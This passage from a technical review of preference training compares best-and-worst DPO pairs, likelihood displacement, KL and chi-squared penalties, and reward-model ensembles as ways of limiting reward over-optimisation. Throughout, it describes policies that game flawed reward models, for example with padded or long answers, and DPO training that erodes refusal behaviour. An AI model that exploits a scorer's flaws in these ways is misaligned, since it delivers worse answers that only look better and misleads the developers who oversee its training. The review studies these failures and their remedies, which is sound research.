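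This argument substitutes the reward model's scores for the policy's log-probability ratios in the DPO loss. Those ratios start at zero, so every pair begins with the same loss, ln 2, however far apart its scores are. The loss on a pair flattens only after the policy has learned to tell the two responses apart, which could happen quickly if the worst of 400 is garbled or off topic. But a pair with a flat loss has almost no further effect on the policy, which would explain a wasted training signal better than overfitting. There is also no direct evidence of overfitting, because Xiao and colleagues measured the loss only on training pairs, during a single pass through the data.

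Scoring errors are another possible cause. If errors among the highest scores were to blame, training with a chosen response at μ + 2σ should have worked better than training with the highest-scored one. It made little difference when the rejected response was at μ − 2σ, and the results were slightly worse when the rejected response was the lowest-scored one. Errors among the lowest scores remain possible, because ArmoRM may give some of its very lowest scores to sound answers, such as justified refusals. The more samples it scores, the more often such an answer would be ranked last.

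AlpacaEval win rates cannot show whether the decline was over-optimisation, because they measure the finished policy and there was no gold reward for the training responses. A stronger judge could have graded the worst-of-400 responses to see how many were actually good. The trained policies' ArmoRM scores would also have helped. If those scores rose while the win rate fell, the decline would be over-optimisation, and if they fell as well, the pairs had trained the policy less effectively.

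The result limits how far one can generalise from Zhang, Wang and colleagues' theorem that errors among low scores do little damage. In these experiments, the choice of low-scored response mattered more than the choice between two very high-scored ones.

### Good responses that end up rejected

In *Sail into the Headwind*, Rashidinejad and Tian (2024) name the errors at both ends of the ranking. In Type I reward hacking, poor responses appear better than they are, and the policy learns to produce them. In Type II reward hacking, decent responses appear worse than they are, and the policy learns to avoid them, which can make a good starting model worse. Choosing the padded answer D in the bread example is a Type I error. A scorer that favours length also makes Type II errors more likely, because it tends to rank correct short answers last.

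Rashidinejad and Tian analyse errors that arise by chance where data are sparse. Suppose the starting policy already prefers the best of three options, but that option appears in only one comparison and loses by chance. DPO then sharply lowers its probability. They construct a problem of this sort with rewards between 0 and 1. There is at least a 10% chance that the trained policy's reward falls more than 0.1 below that of the best available policy, however many comparisons of the other options the data contain. The result covers DPO at any β and several related methods, including DPO with an added supervised term on the chosen response.

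Their remedy, POWER-DL, has two parts. POWER deals with Type I errors. It looks for the policy that does best under the least favourable reward function that still fits the data, so a response with little support cannot count on a high reward. It also favours policies that spread their probability widely. With |y| for the length of a response, the loss in its practical form is

L = −log sigmoid( β · [ ln π(chosen)/|chosen| − ln π(rejected)/|rejected| + 1/|chosen| − 1/|rejected| ] ) − ηβ · ln π(chosen)/|chosen|.

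The last term is ordinary fine-tuning on the chosen response, with weight η. Dividing by length stops a response from counting more just because it is longer. POWER provably finds the best policy in the paper's Type I example but still fails in the Type II example.

The second part, dynamic labels, is meant to correct that failure. Each pair starts with a label of 1, meaning full trust in the recorded preference. At every training step, the label moves part of the way towards the value at which the pair would no longer change the policy. If a comparison is common in the data, the policy learns the recorded preference before the label reaches that value, but on rare comparisons the label reaches it before the policy has changed much.

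Rashidinejad and Tian tested the method on several kinds of data, including best-and-worst pairs scored by ArmoRM. Starting from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, they obtained these length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2:

| Method | Best and worst of 10, HelpSteer2 prompts | Best and worst of 5, UltraFeedback prompts |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 33.4% | 33.4% |
| DPO | 40.9% | 44.2% |
| DPO with supervised term | 39.9% | 46.0% |
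| POWER | 43.5% | 46.9% |
| POWER-DL | 47.2% | 49.0% |

Dynamic labels added 3.6 points on the first set of prompts and 2.0 on the second. On the UltraFeedback prompts, however, DPO and POWER-DL had nearly equal win rates before correction for length (43.6% and 43.8%). POWER-DL's advantage there appears only after the correction, so part of its effect is to avoid long answers. The same starting model scored 23.75% in Xiao and colleagues' tests, so the two papers' win rates are not comparable.

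Dynamic labels probably cannot correct a biased scorer. They protect the policy from preferences with little support in the data, but a reward model that underrates short answers will reject them on thousands of prompts. This gives the preference against short answers plenty of support, and the method is designed to learn well-supported preferences. Rashidinejad and Tian leave the combination of chance errors and a systematically wrong reward to future work.

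### When both responses become less likely

The DPO loss can fall even when the chosen response becomes less likely. Suppose β is 0.1 and training makes the chosen response 10 times less likely and the rejected one 1,000 times less likely. The loss then falls from 0.69 to 0.49.

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, use the term likelihood displacement for when the average log-probability of the chosen responses falls along with the loss. The lost probability moves to other responses. Displacement is benign if those responses are just as good, such as paraphrases, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

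"Unintentional Unalignment: Likelihood Displacement in Direct Preference Optimization" shows that training a model to prefer one answer to another can make the preferred answer less likely, even in very simple settings. Small models were trained on a single prompt that asked whether they agreed with a statement, with one-word answers as the training responses. When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" dropped from 0.85 to as little as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the answers that became more likely.

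A language model scores each word by multiplying its internal state, a list of numbers, by a vector for that word. A training step on a pair shifts the state in the direction of the chosen word's vector minus the rejected word's. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chosen word "No" has the vector (3, 0), the rejected word "Never" has (4, 1), and a third word, "Yes", has (−3, 0). The shift is then in the direction (−1, −1). Adding (−1, −1) to the state changes the score of "No" by −3, that of "Never" by −5 and that of "Yes" by +3. "No" gains on "Never", as the loss requires, but "Yes" gains on both.

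Similar pairs are the most dangerous, because subtracting one vector from the other removes most of what they share. For longer responses, Razin and colleagues measure similarity by

CHES = ⟨S(chosen), S(rejected)⟩ − ‖S(chosen)‖²,

where S is the sum of the model's internal states over the words of a response and ⟨·,·⟩ is the inner product. Pairs with a high CHES score contributed most to displacement in the datasets they examined. The effect can undo safety training. When they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on preference pairs meant to make it refuse harmful requests, its refusal rate on a safety benchmark fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Removing the pairs with high CHES scores prevented this, and worked better than adding a supervised term to the loss.

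*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes a related cause that it calls semantic spillover, in which lowering the probability of a rejected response can also lower the probability of a chosen response with a similar meaning.

This is an argument for best-and-worst pairs, since responses with very different scores often differ in content too. But the best and worst responses can still be nearly identical, for example when all ten samples are similar refusals. LLM-jp's rule of dropping pairs with small score margins would remove many such cases.

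Wide margins did not solve the problem in the BoNBoN experiments. Gui and colleagues found that when the loss depended only on the gap, both responses lost probability, which tended to go to very long responses. Estimated KL divergence was a poor indicator of the change in length. The supervised term in the BoNBoN objective counters this shift because it rises whenever the best sample becomes less likely.

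The weight of the supervised term is hard to set. *Rethinking DPO* compares how strongly DPO and the supervised term raise the probability of the chosen response. DPO's contribution is β · sigmoid(r(rejected) − r(chosen)), where r is β times the log-ratio of the policy's probability to the reference policy's. DPO's contribution shrinks towards zero as the policy learns the pair, while the supervised term's stays at its fixed weight. With β = 0.1 and a weight of 1, the supervised term is at least ten times as strong from the outset. In the paper's two-response example, weights of 0.01 and 0.1 failed to correct DPO's behaviour, a weight of 1 corrected it, and a weight of 10 moved the policy far from the reference.

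The same paper proposes a loss that limits what the policy can gain by suppressing the rejected response. Bounded-DPO replaces that response's probability in the loss with a mixture,

π_mix = λ · π + (1 − λ) · π_ref,

with λ between 0 and 1. However far the policy pushes the rejected response down, the mixture cannot drop below (1 − λ) times its reference probability. For a single pair this gives a simple guarantee. If the loss never rises above its starting value, the chosen response keeps at least (1 − λ) of its original probability, so λ = 0.5 means that it can at most halve.

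*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) cited about a dozen papers on DPO's tendency to drive the probabilities of both the chosen and rejected responses towards zero, and looked for variants of the loss that resist it. *ACPO* (2026) found the same pattern in models that process images as well as text. Under standard DPO, the chosen response's log-probability ratio rose briefly and then declined steadily. An asymmetric constraint that puts most of the pressure on the rejected response kept the ratio stable. In September, *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) still treated displacement as a problem to be solved and named the similarity of the paired responses as a cause.

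### Extreme pairs for training a reward model

Best-and-worst pairs can also be used to train a reward model. In *West-of-N*, Pace, Mallinson and colleagues (2024) trained a preference model on half of a human-labelled dataset, drew 64 responses to each of the remaining prompts, and used the model to pick the best and worst. They then trained a new reward model on equal amounts of human-labelled and machine-selected pairs. Its accuracy on held-out human judgements rose by up to about 2.3%, while Stiennon and colleagues had gained about 1% by doubling the amount of human data. Policies trained against the new reward models also improved, as judged by GPT-4 and by a separate model trained on held-out human preferences.

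Whether the method helped depended on the number of samples, n. With n = 2, it made the reward model worse, because the first model had to label every pair, including close calls that it often got wrong. As n grew to 64, the labels became more accurate and the gains increased. Keeping only the pairs with the most confident labels helped further, as did dropping those whose responses were least likely under the policy. Pace and colleagues checked whether a large n led to exploitation of the first model's errors and found no sign of it up to n = 64.

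They also prove a lower bound on the probability that the label is correct. The proof assumes that, for every possible pair, the first model's estimate of the probability that one response is better is within ε of the truth. As n grows, the estimate for the best-and-worst pair approaches the highest that the model assigns to any pair. The true probability for that pair is at most ε lower, and the model may have underestimated the clearest true preference by another ε. If some pair has a true preference probability of 1, the label is therefore correct in this limit with probability at least 1 − 2ε. With ε = 0.1, for example, that probability is at least 80%.

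The assumption leaves out the case that matters most for over-optimisation, where a rare flaw makes the reward model score a bad response far above a good one. ε is then close to 1 and the guarantee is useless, even if the reward model ranks nearly all other pairs correctly.

A sample size of 64 helped here, although Xiao and colleagues' policies had begun to get worse by n = 60. This may be because a reward model only has to rank the responses in a pair, so an obviously bad example cannot make it assign more probability to strange text. It may also have helped that half of its training data came from human judgements, which could correct some of the first model's mistakes.

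Even perfect labels do not make a large n free of cost, as Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, show. They assume that the selection always finds the truly best and worst responses and ask what a Bradley-Terry reward model learns from the resulting pairs. If the worst response comes from a separate set of n samples, and ties are negligible, the answer is

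r(y) = (n − 1) · ln( Q(y) / (1 − Q(y)) ) + constant,

where Q(y) is the response's true quality quantile. The fitted reward ranks all responses correctly, and its margins grow in proportion to n − 1. The margin between responses at the 50th and 60th percentiles is 0.4 at n = 2 and 2.8 at n = 8. Wider margins are easier to learn, since a given estimation error is less likely to reverse the order. When both responses come from the same set, as in practice, no exact formula exists, but the fitted margins approach these as n grows.

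The drawback is that middling responses disappear from the data. Both members of a best-and-worst pair lie between the 30th and 70th percentiles only if all n samples do. That happens for 16% of pairs at n = 2, 1% at n = 5 and 0.07% at n = 8. Pukdee and colleagues measure the loss by what they call connectivity, which is low if two reward functions can nearly agree on the training comparisons and still disagree widely on the comparisons that matter later. Their bounds on it shrink roughly exponentially with n. They derive two design rules:

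- Use a larger n when preference labels are scarce, and a smaller n when generating responses is the main cost.
- Shape the distribution of candidates so that many of them fall between the responses that the reward model will most need to tell apart.

In experiments with synthetic data, the best n fell as the number of pairs grew. From 8,192 pairs onwards, n = 2 matched or beat larger values, and with 131,072 pairs it was up to 10% more accurate than n = 8. On UltraFeedback prompts, with a Skywork reward model used as the ground truth, small values of n eventually matched larger ones but never beat them. Training on 8,192 pairs with n = 2 gave the same accuracy as 2,048 pairs with n = 16, with half as many generated responses. Pairing the best response with the worst worked better than pairing it with a random one when data were scarce, and about equally well when data were plentiful.

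The researchers tested the second rule by varying the share of candidates from each part of the score range. For a reward model separating harmful from acceptable answers, adding low-scoring candidates improved accuracy and adding high-scoring ones reduced it. On school mathematics, adding the highest-scoring candidates also reduced accuracy, probably because most of the original candidates were already as good as the correct answers in the test.

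The loss of middling comparisons could also affect DPO because it fits the same Bradley-Terry formula, though Pukdee and colleagues did not study trained policies. This loss is unlikely to be the main reason for the decline that Xiao and colleagues measured. Moving the rejected response from the lowest score to μ − 2σ was enough to recover seven points, even though the data still excluded the middle of the range.

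## KL constraints: what they limit and what they miss

Developers usually guard against over-optimisation by limiting the KL divergence between the policy and the reference policy. The reward model was typically trained on comparisons between samples from the reference policy or a similar one, so its scores should be most reliable there. The limit's effectiveness depends on how developers impose it and on whether the policy must diverge from the reference policy by many nats to reach the reward model's worst errors.

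### Penalties, caps, DPO's β and small samples

In reinforcement learning, a KL penalty discourages the policy from drifting away from a reference model unless the drift raises the reward by more than the penalty. Developers estimate the divergence using responses newly sampled from the current policy. If training keeps only the best- and worst-scored rollouts, the estimate should still use every rollout, because the two extremes are not a representative sample of the policy's output.

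A hard cap sets a maximum divergence instead of adding a penalty for it. Developers can hold the policy near the cap by adjusting β during training, or they can stop training when the policy reaches the cap. In theory, a cap and a penalty lead to the same policies, since each cap corresponds to some value of β. Early stopping also works for DPO on best-and-worst pairs, provided that developers measure divergence or output quality during training.

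DPO's β restrains the policy less than its origin in the KL-penalised objective suggests. The loss depends on the policy only through the gap between the two responses' log-probability ratios, not through its overall divergence from the reference model. In a best-and-worst pair, the higher-scored response is always labelled as preferred. A certain preference implies an infinite difference in reward, so the loss keeps falling as the gap widens, whatever the value of β. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) reports this as the main argument for IPO, since DPO overfits and neglects its KL term when preferences are deterministic or nearly deterministic.

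β controls how soon the pressure to widen the gap fades. The pressure is proportional to sigmoid(−β · gap), so it drops to a tenth of its initial strength at a gap of 29 nats if β is 0.1, and at 5.9 nats if β is 0.5. The LLM-jp team used β = 0.5 with four samples per prompt, for which BoNBoN's theorem gives an expected gap of 5.5. With β = 0.1, training would have kept pushing to widen the gap well past that value.

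IPO's squared loss penalises overshooting its fixed gap. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) notes that this keeps the ratio between the two responses' probabilities near its value under the reference policy, which minimising the DPO loss does not. In Rafailov and colleagues' experiments, IPO generally ended with a lower divergence than DPO at the same β. But *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* points out that limiting the ratio within a pair does not limit the policy, since both responses can still lose probability together.

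Keeping n small limits how far the training target diverges from the reference policy, even without a penalty. Best-of-8, for example, stays within about 1.2 nats. Gui and colleagues consider this an advantage over an explicit penalty because the divergence doesn't have to be estimated, so the optimiser cannot exploit errors in the estimate. However, the limit applies to the best-of-n distribution, not necessarily to a policy trained on samples from it. DPO can move the policy further from the reference than best-of-n does, and repeated rounds of sampling and training compound the selection.

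### When limiting KL is enough

Kwa and colleagues prove a result (Theorem 4) that favours the KL penalty. It assumes that the score is the sum of quality V and error X, that V and X are independent and light-tailed, that V has no upper limit, and that scores are continuous. Under these assumptions, the mean quality of the best policy under the penalised objective grows without limit as the penalty weight β shrinks towards zero.

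The penalised solution multiplies each response's probability by a factor that splits in two:

exp( (V + X)/β ) = exp( V/β ) · exp( X/β ).

Because V and X are independent, the second factor shifts the distribution of errors without changing the distribution of quality. If V and X are both standard normal, the policy's mean quality is 1/β and its divergence is 1/β². Moving 1 nat from the reference policy therefore raises quality by 1 standard deviation, and moving 4 nats raises it by 2. With a perfect reward model the gains would be 1.41 and 2.83, so the error reduces the gain at a given divergence but never reverses it. The argument requires tails lighter than exponential, because otherwise no best policy exists once β is small enough.

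In practice, a reward model's errors probably depend on the quality of the response. If so, a KL limit protects the policy only if reaching bad, overrated responses requires a large KL divergence from the reference model.

### The price of a rare flaw

A policy can exploit flaws in the reward model while its KL divergence from the reference model stays small. Suppose that 1 in 200 of the reference model's responses has a flaw that the reward model overrates. A policy that always produces the flaw, and otherwise writes as before, has a divergence of ln 200, or about 5.3 nats. If it produces the flaw half of the time, the divergence is 2.0 nats, and if it does so a tenth of the time, only 0.2. For a 300-word answer, 5.3 nats is less than 0.02 nats per word. Even if the flaw originally appeared in one response in a million, a policy that always produced it would have a divergence of only 13.8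 nats.

The KL penalty for a behaviour depends on how rare it was in the reference model, not on how much harm it does. A harmful habit and a useful one that each appear in 1 response in 200 incur the same penalty, so a stricter limit holds back both. Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that a scoring error matters most when it reverses the sign of a response's advantage, because training then encourages a response that it should discourage. A KL penalty slows both this update and correct ones.

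A KL constraint can also allow a large change in response length. Suppose that response lengths follow a normal distribution with a mean of 100 words and a standard deviation of 50. Doubling the mean while keeping the same standard deviation produces a KL divergence of 2 nats. This is less than the 3.2 nats produced by best-of-64 selection, even though readers would notice the change in length at once.

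Gui and colleagues give two explanations for why their KL estimates missed large changes in response length. Policies at the same divergence can behave very differently, and the divergence is hard to estimate from a limited number of long texts. A moderate KL estimate is therefore poor evidence that DPO or IPO training on best-and-worst pairs has left the style of the answers unchanged. Measuring length directly is easy and more informative.

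A tight KL limit may even increase a policy's reliance on length. Rafailov and colleagues found that length alone predicted the log-probability ratios of DPO-trained policies better when the KL budget was small, and also when the model was small. They hypothesise that a policy with little capacity to change learns the simplest features first. This is a correlation across training runs, so it does not prove that the tighter limit caused the reliance on length.

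### Training with and without a KL penalty

Gao and colleagues tested the KL penalty in 2022, using a policy and a proxy reward model of 1.2 billion parameters each. None of the penalty strengths they tried measurably improved the gold reward at a given divergence. A penalty only made the gold reward level off earlier, much like stopping an unpenalised run early. It did raise the proxy reward at a given divergence, which widened the gap between proxy and gold reward, so they left it out of their other experiments.

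The researchers caution that the result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, the settings that developers choose before training. Even the runs without an explicit penalty had some restraint, because PPO discourages each update from moving far from a recent version of the policy, which indirectly slows the drift from the reference. This indirect restraint seemed to cause less over-optimisation than an explicit penalty, and the researchers did not know why.

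If a KL penalty works like early stopping, developers still have to know where to stop. They cannot work this out from the divergence alone, because the gold reward peaks at different divergences for different reward models and training methods. Gao and colleagues explain that a policy can drift in ways that increase the divergence without affecting either the learned or the gold reward, while a small, targeted change can alter its behaviour substantially.

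Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They used gpt-oss-120b as the gold judge and trained a 14-billion-parameter judge on its grades. This smaller judge, which scored responses without reasoning first, supplied the reward for an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy. They tried KL penalty weights of 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1, and the gold judge's scores showed similar reward hacking at every weight.

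The teams behind GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3 omitted the KL penalty for tasks with rule-based rewards, where it slows training and may bring no benefit, according to *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026). Ackermann and colleagues warn that omitting it is riskier when a reward model or a language-model judge supplies the score.

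Gradient regularisation, an alternative to a KL penalty, penalises the size of the reward's gradient with respect to the policy's parameters. This favours policies whose reward changes little under small changes to those parameters. The rationale is that exploits are often narrow, as when a particular format makes a judge accept a wrong answer. The method outperformed a KL penalty in experiments with reward models, rule-based mathematics rewards and language-model judges. However, the supporting theory assumes that responses are continuous, which text is not, and it does not rule out broad regions where the reward is wrong. A length bonus that rises smoothly with every added word might create such a region.

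Two other experiments from 2026 gave conflicting results on whether the KL term helps when a program checks the answers. In *SAGE* (2026), GRPO without the term earned higher rewards during training but did substantially worse in the final evaluation than GRPO with it. The runs without the term also had smaller gradients throughout, which the paper attributes to a collapse onto a narrow range of outputs. Although a rise in gradient size coincided with reward hacking in one of Ackermann and colleagues' runs, the *SAGE* result means that small gradients are not a reliable sign that training is going well.

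*Wrong the Same Way* (2026) reports a case in which raising the KL penalty coefficient β to 0.3 cut accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%. This can happen because the exact solution of the penalised objective multiplies the probabilities of equally rewarded responses by the same factor. If a checker accepts some wrong answers along with the right ones, the accepted answers keep the same relative proportions as in the reference policy. Training with little or no penalty had reduced the share of wrong answers among those accepted, and the stronger penalty undid that improvement.

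The paper concludes that the penalty helps only when the reference policy's mix is better than the one training would reach without the penalty. This could explain the disagreement with *SAGE*, though neither experiment tested it. All of these studies used online reinforcement learning, so they are only indirect evidence about DPO on best-and-worst pairs.

### Heavy-tailed errors at almost no divergence

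A KL limit can also fail when the scores are heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues prove (Theorem 1) that for any heavy-tailed distribution with a finite mean, any value M and any ε > 0, there is another distribution with a mean above M that lies within ε nats of the original.

The proof constructs one. Choose a high threshold t and raise the probability of exceeding it to c/t, keeping the relative probabilities on each side unchanged. Values above t contribute at least t · c/t = c to the mean, however high the threshold. The divergence is at most about

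(c/t) · ln( 1 / P(X > t) ).

For a heavy tail, P(X > t) eventually exceeds e^(−a·t) for every positive a. The logarithm is then less than a·t, and the divergence is less than a·c. Since a can be arbitrarily small, the divergence goes to zero as t grows, while the gain in the mean remains.

For example, suppose errors exceed t with probability 1/t³ for t ≥ 1, and take c = 10. The increase in mean error is then about 15 in every row of the table.

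| Threshold t | Original probability of exceeding t | New probability | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in a million | 10% | 1.06 |
| 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1% | 0.15 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 10^18 | 0.001% | 0.0003 |

With normally distributed errors of standard deviation 1, the same increase would require a KL divergence of at least 112 nats. More generally, Theorem 2 shows that for any light-tailed distribution, a bounded KL divergence allows only a bounded change in the mean, and this change approaches zero as the divergence does.

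Theorem 3 extends the construction to language models. A model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the reward depends only on the finished text. Any distribution over finished texts therefore has a policy that produces it, including a distribution that makes the highest-scored texts slightly more common. If scores under the reference policy are heavy-tailed and have a finite mean, a policy can reach arbitrarily high proxy reward with almost no KL divergence from the reference policy.

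If quality is light-tailed, Theorem 2 implies that such policies are no better on average than the reference policy. Kwa and colleagues call this failure to improve "catastrophic Goodhart"; the term does not mean that quality falls. In the last row of the table, the policy changes about one response in 100,000, so the average score rises by 15 points but a user would hardly notice a difference. None of these three theorems requires error and quality to be independent.

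Kwa and colleagues tested only two open reward models, and neither looked heavy-tailed enough for this to happen. One was Starling. The other, a smaller Pythia-based model, also gave roughly normal scores on 30,000 sequences of random tokens. The highest-scored text they found for Starling was extremely improbable under the Llama model. Producing it 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and raise the average reward by only about 0.02.

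Kwa and colleagues also doubt that training would find the bad policies even if errors were heavy-tailed. The theorems show only that such policies exist among many with high rewards, and the outcome depends on how training proceeds. They think reward and divergence would more likely both keep growing with a KL penalty, which leaves room for real improvement.

They are more worried about a hard cap on KL divergence. In their toy model, policies can differ in the quality of their ordinary responses, how often they exploit the reward model, and how extreme the exploits are. Once the average reward is large, the most efficient way to raise it further without exceeding the cap is to make the exploits more extreme and let the quality of ordinary responses fall.

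A bounded reward removes the problem. DPO on best-and-worst pairs already avoids it, since DPO ignores the size of the scores. Clipping rewards has drawbacks when large rewards are genuine, however. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, which would have no incentive to account for huge gains or losses if developers clipped its profits.

### Penalising rare responses more heavily

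The rare flaw is cheap because KL charges for the logarithm of the increase in probability. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, propose adding a penalty on the increase itself. Write z for π(y)/π_ref(y), the factor by which training has multiplied a response's probability. The chi-squared divergence is

χ²(π ‖ π_ref) = ½ · E_ref[ (z − 1)² ] = ½ · ( E_π[z] − 1 ),

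where the first average is over the reference policy's responses and the second over the trained policy's. KL is the trained policy's average of ln z. Making a behaviour universal when half of the responses already have it costs 0.69 nats of KL or 0.5 units of chi-squared. For a behaviour found in 1 response in 200, the costs are 5.3 and 99.5. Rarity makes the change about 8 times as expensive under KL and 199 times as expensive under chi-squared.

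The effect on the trained policy can be large. Suppose the reward model scores one kind of response 1 and all others 0, and β is 0.1. The table compares the exact solutions with KL alone and with the sum of the two divergences.

| Share of responses scored 1 before training | After training, KL | After training, KL and chi-squared |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 10% | over 99.9% | 72% |
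| 0.5% | 99% | 4.4% |

The combined penalty hardly affects a better response that is already common, but it stops the rare response from dominating the output. If rewards range from 0 to R, the KL penalty alone lets training multiply a response's probability by up to about exp(R/β), while the combined penalty limits the factor to roughly 1 + R/β. At R = 1 and β = 0.1, these limits are about 22,000 and 11.

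Chi-squared also has a direct connection to the reward model's accuracy. Let ε² be the average squared error on the reference policy's responses. The average error on the trained policy's responses is E_ref[z · |error|], and by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality this is at most

√( E_ref[z²] · ε² ) = √( (1 + 2χ²) · ε² ).

For a policy that always produces a response found once in 200 reference samples, 1 + 2χ² is 200, so the bound equals the √(n · ε²) error term for best-of-200. The bound guarantees that a reward model that is accurate on reference samples stays accurate for the trained policy if the chi-squared divergence is small. A small KL divergence does not guarantee this without further assumptions about the errors.

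Huang, Zhan and colleagues turn this into a training method, χPO, by replacing ln z with z + ln z in the DPO loss and clipping the resulting gap. They illustrate the difference with an example that has four possible responses and a dataset of n comparisons. A safe response worth 0.5 makes up half of the reference policy's output. Two rare responses, one worth 1 and the other worth 0, have a probability of 1/(2n) each, and a fourth response, also worth 0, makes up the rest. The data may well contain neither rare response, and the fitted reward can then confuse the two.

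With n = 100 and β = 0.1, the KL solution then gives the worthless rare response a probability of 60%. Mean quality falls to 0.20, below the reference policy's 0.26. The combined penalty gives that response 3% and the safe one 93%, for a mean quality of 0.47. Raising β to 0.2 would increase the KL solution's mean quality to 0.42 here, but the paper also constructs problems in which no value of β works well for DPO.

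The guarantee for χPO assumes that annotators compare random samples from the reference policy, that their choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, and that the policy class contains the ideal solution. Under these assumptions, χPO performs nearly as well as any policy whose responses the data cover well. Huang, Block and colleagues use the same divergence to choose among finished answers without training.

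Best-and-worst pairs break the first two assumptions, because the scorer selects the responses and always prefers the one it scored higher. The change to the loss also does little to limit how far the rejected response's probability falls. When z is far below 1, z + ln z is almost the same as ln z, so training can still widen the gap by lowering that probability until the clipping takes effect.

The penalty also holds back rare responses whether or not the reward model scores them correctly. If the response found in 1 sample in 200 is a correct proof, holding it to 4.4% is a serious loss. The penalty barely restrains a flaw that is already common. If half of the reference policy's answers are padded and the reward model favours padding, both penalties in the table let nearly every answer become padded.

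## Reward-model ensembles

An ensemble of reward models is meant to make the scores more accurate, whereas a KL penalty only restrains the policy. Developers train several reward models, score every response with all of them, and combine the results before picking the best and worst samples. If the models make different mistakes, a response that one of them overrates will usually get ordinary scores from the others and no longer rank among the best.

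### How combining scores changes the extremes

In the Gaussian case, where quality and scoring error are both standard normal, half of a high score is error on average. Averaging k models divides the variance of their independent errors by k but does not reduce error that all the models share. The table shows the mean quality of the highest-scored of eight samples, first for models with independent errors and then for models that share half of their error variance.

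| Reward models averaged | Independent errors | Half of the error shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.01 | 1.01 |
| 5 | 1.30 | 1.13 |
| 20 | 1.39 | 1.15 |
| No limit | 1.42 | 1.16 |

With independent errors, a large ensemble approaches a perfect scorer. With shared errors, five models already provide about three quarters of the possible improvement.

How developers combine the scores matters more when errors are rare and extreme. Suppose each of three reward models overrates a different flaw, and each flaw appears independently in 1 response in 200. With one model, the best-of-100 response is flawed 39% of the time. If developers use the lowest of the three scores, a response benefits only if it has all three flaws, which happens once in 8 million samples. If they use the average, a single flaw is enough to win, provided the overrating is so extreme that a third of it still beats every sound response.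 The share of flawed winners then rises to 78%. If all three models overrate the same flaw, the share stays at 39% under either rule.

### The mean, the minimum and the variance penalty

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways to combine the scores r₁, …, r_k of k reward models:

- the mean, (r₁ + … + r_k)/k;
- the minimum, which they call worst-case optimisation;
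- the mean minus λ times the variance of the k scores, which they call uncertainty-weighted optimisation.

In the following invented example, each rule chooses a different response. The last column uses λ = 0.25.

| Response | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Mean | Minimum | Mean − λ · variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | **9** | 1 | 2 | 4.0 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Q | 8 | 8 | 2 | **6.0** | 2 | 4.0 |
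| R | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4.0 | **4** | 4.0 |
| S | 3 | 6 | 6 | 5.0 | 3 | **4.5** |

P is a padded answer that model 1 scores too highly, so a developer who used model 1 alone would choose it. Q has the highest mean, because its two high scores outweigh a low one. R has the highest minimum, because every model gives it a middling score. S ranks first under the variance penalty.

The best choice depends on why the models score Q differently. Q has the highest mean score, and it is the best response if model 3 underrates it, but a bad one if models 1 and 2 share an error. The scores alone are not enough to tell which is the case.

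The result also depends on λ. The third rule chooses Q if λ is below 1/6 and R if it is above 1/2. Doubling every score doubles the means but quadruples the variances, so a λ that suits one set of reward models may be far too large for another.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) explain a further problem with the minimum in *Helping or Herding?* The zero point of a reward model's scores is arbitrary, so each model can add its own constant to all its scores for a prompt. If model 3's constant were ten points lower, its score would be the minimum for every response, and the ensemble would amount to model 3 alone. Such a shift also distorts the variance, but it doesn't change the ranking by the mean. Eisenstein and colleagues kept the scores centred near zero by adding a small penalty on (r(chosen) + r(rejected))² to the reward model's loss.

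### Caution about the rejected response

The minimum and the variance penalty protect against choosing an overrated response, but they make rejecting an underrated one more likely when they are also used to pick the worst response. Suppose the policy also produces T, a correct but terse answer that scores 0, 6 and 5, and U, a wrong answer that scores 2, 1 and 2. T has the lowest minimum of all six responses, so the worst-case rule would make it the example to avoid, even though two of the three models rate it well.

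Caution therefore requires the rejected response to score low even under the model that rates it highest. U's highest score is 2 and T's is 6, so this rule rejects U. Adding λ times the variance to the mean, instead of subtracting it, has a similar purpose. The plain mean applies the same score to both the chosen and the rejected response, and here it also rejects U.

*ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) applies the same logic to pairs. It places lower and upper confidence bounds on each reward, then computes a cautious probability that one response beats another from the worst-case difference in their rewards, which is the first response's lower bound minus the second's upper bound. The method uses such bounds to decide which responses to collect preferences on. They might also help build best-and-worst pairs for DPO, but that is an untested inference.

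With an ensemble, developers could also compute the margin between two samples' scores under each model and require the smallest margin to be large enough. S's margins over U are 1, 5 and 4 points, and its margins over T are 3, 0 and 1, so S and U are the safer pair because their smallest margin is 1 rather than 0. The arbitrary constant in each model's scores cancels when one score is subtracted from the other.

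The drawback of this caution is that it can exclude answers the policy should learn to avoid, such as P. Model 1 gives P a score of 9, so a rule based on the highest score would never reject it. The training pairs would then contain no examples of the flaw, either to imitate or to avoid.

### Ensembles that differ by random seed

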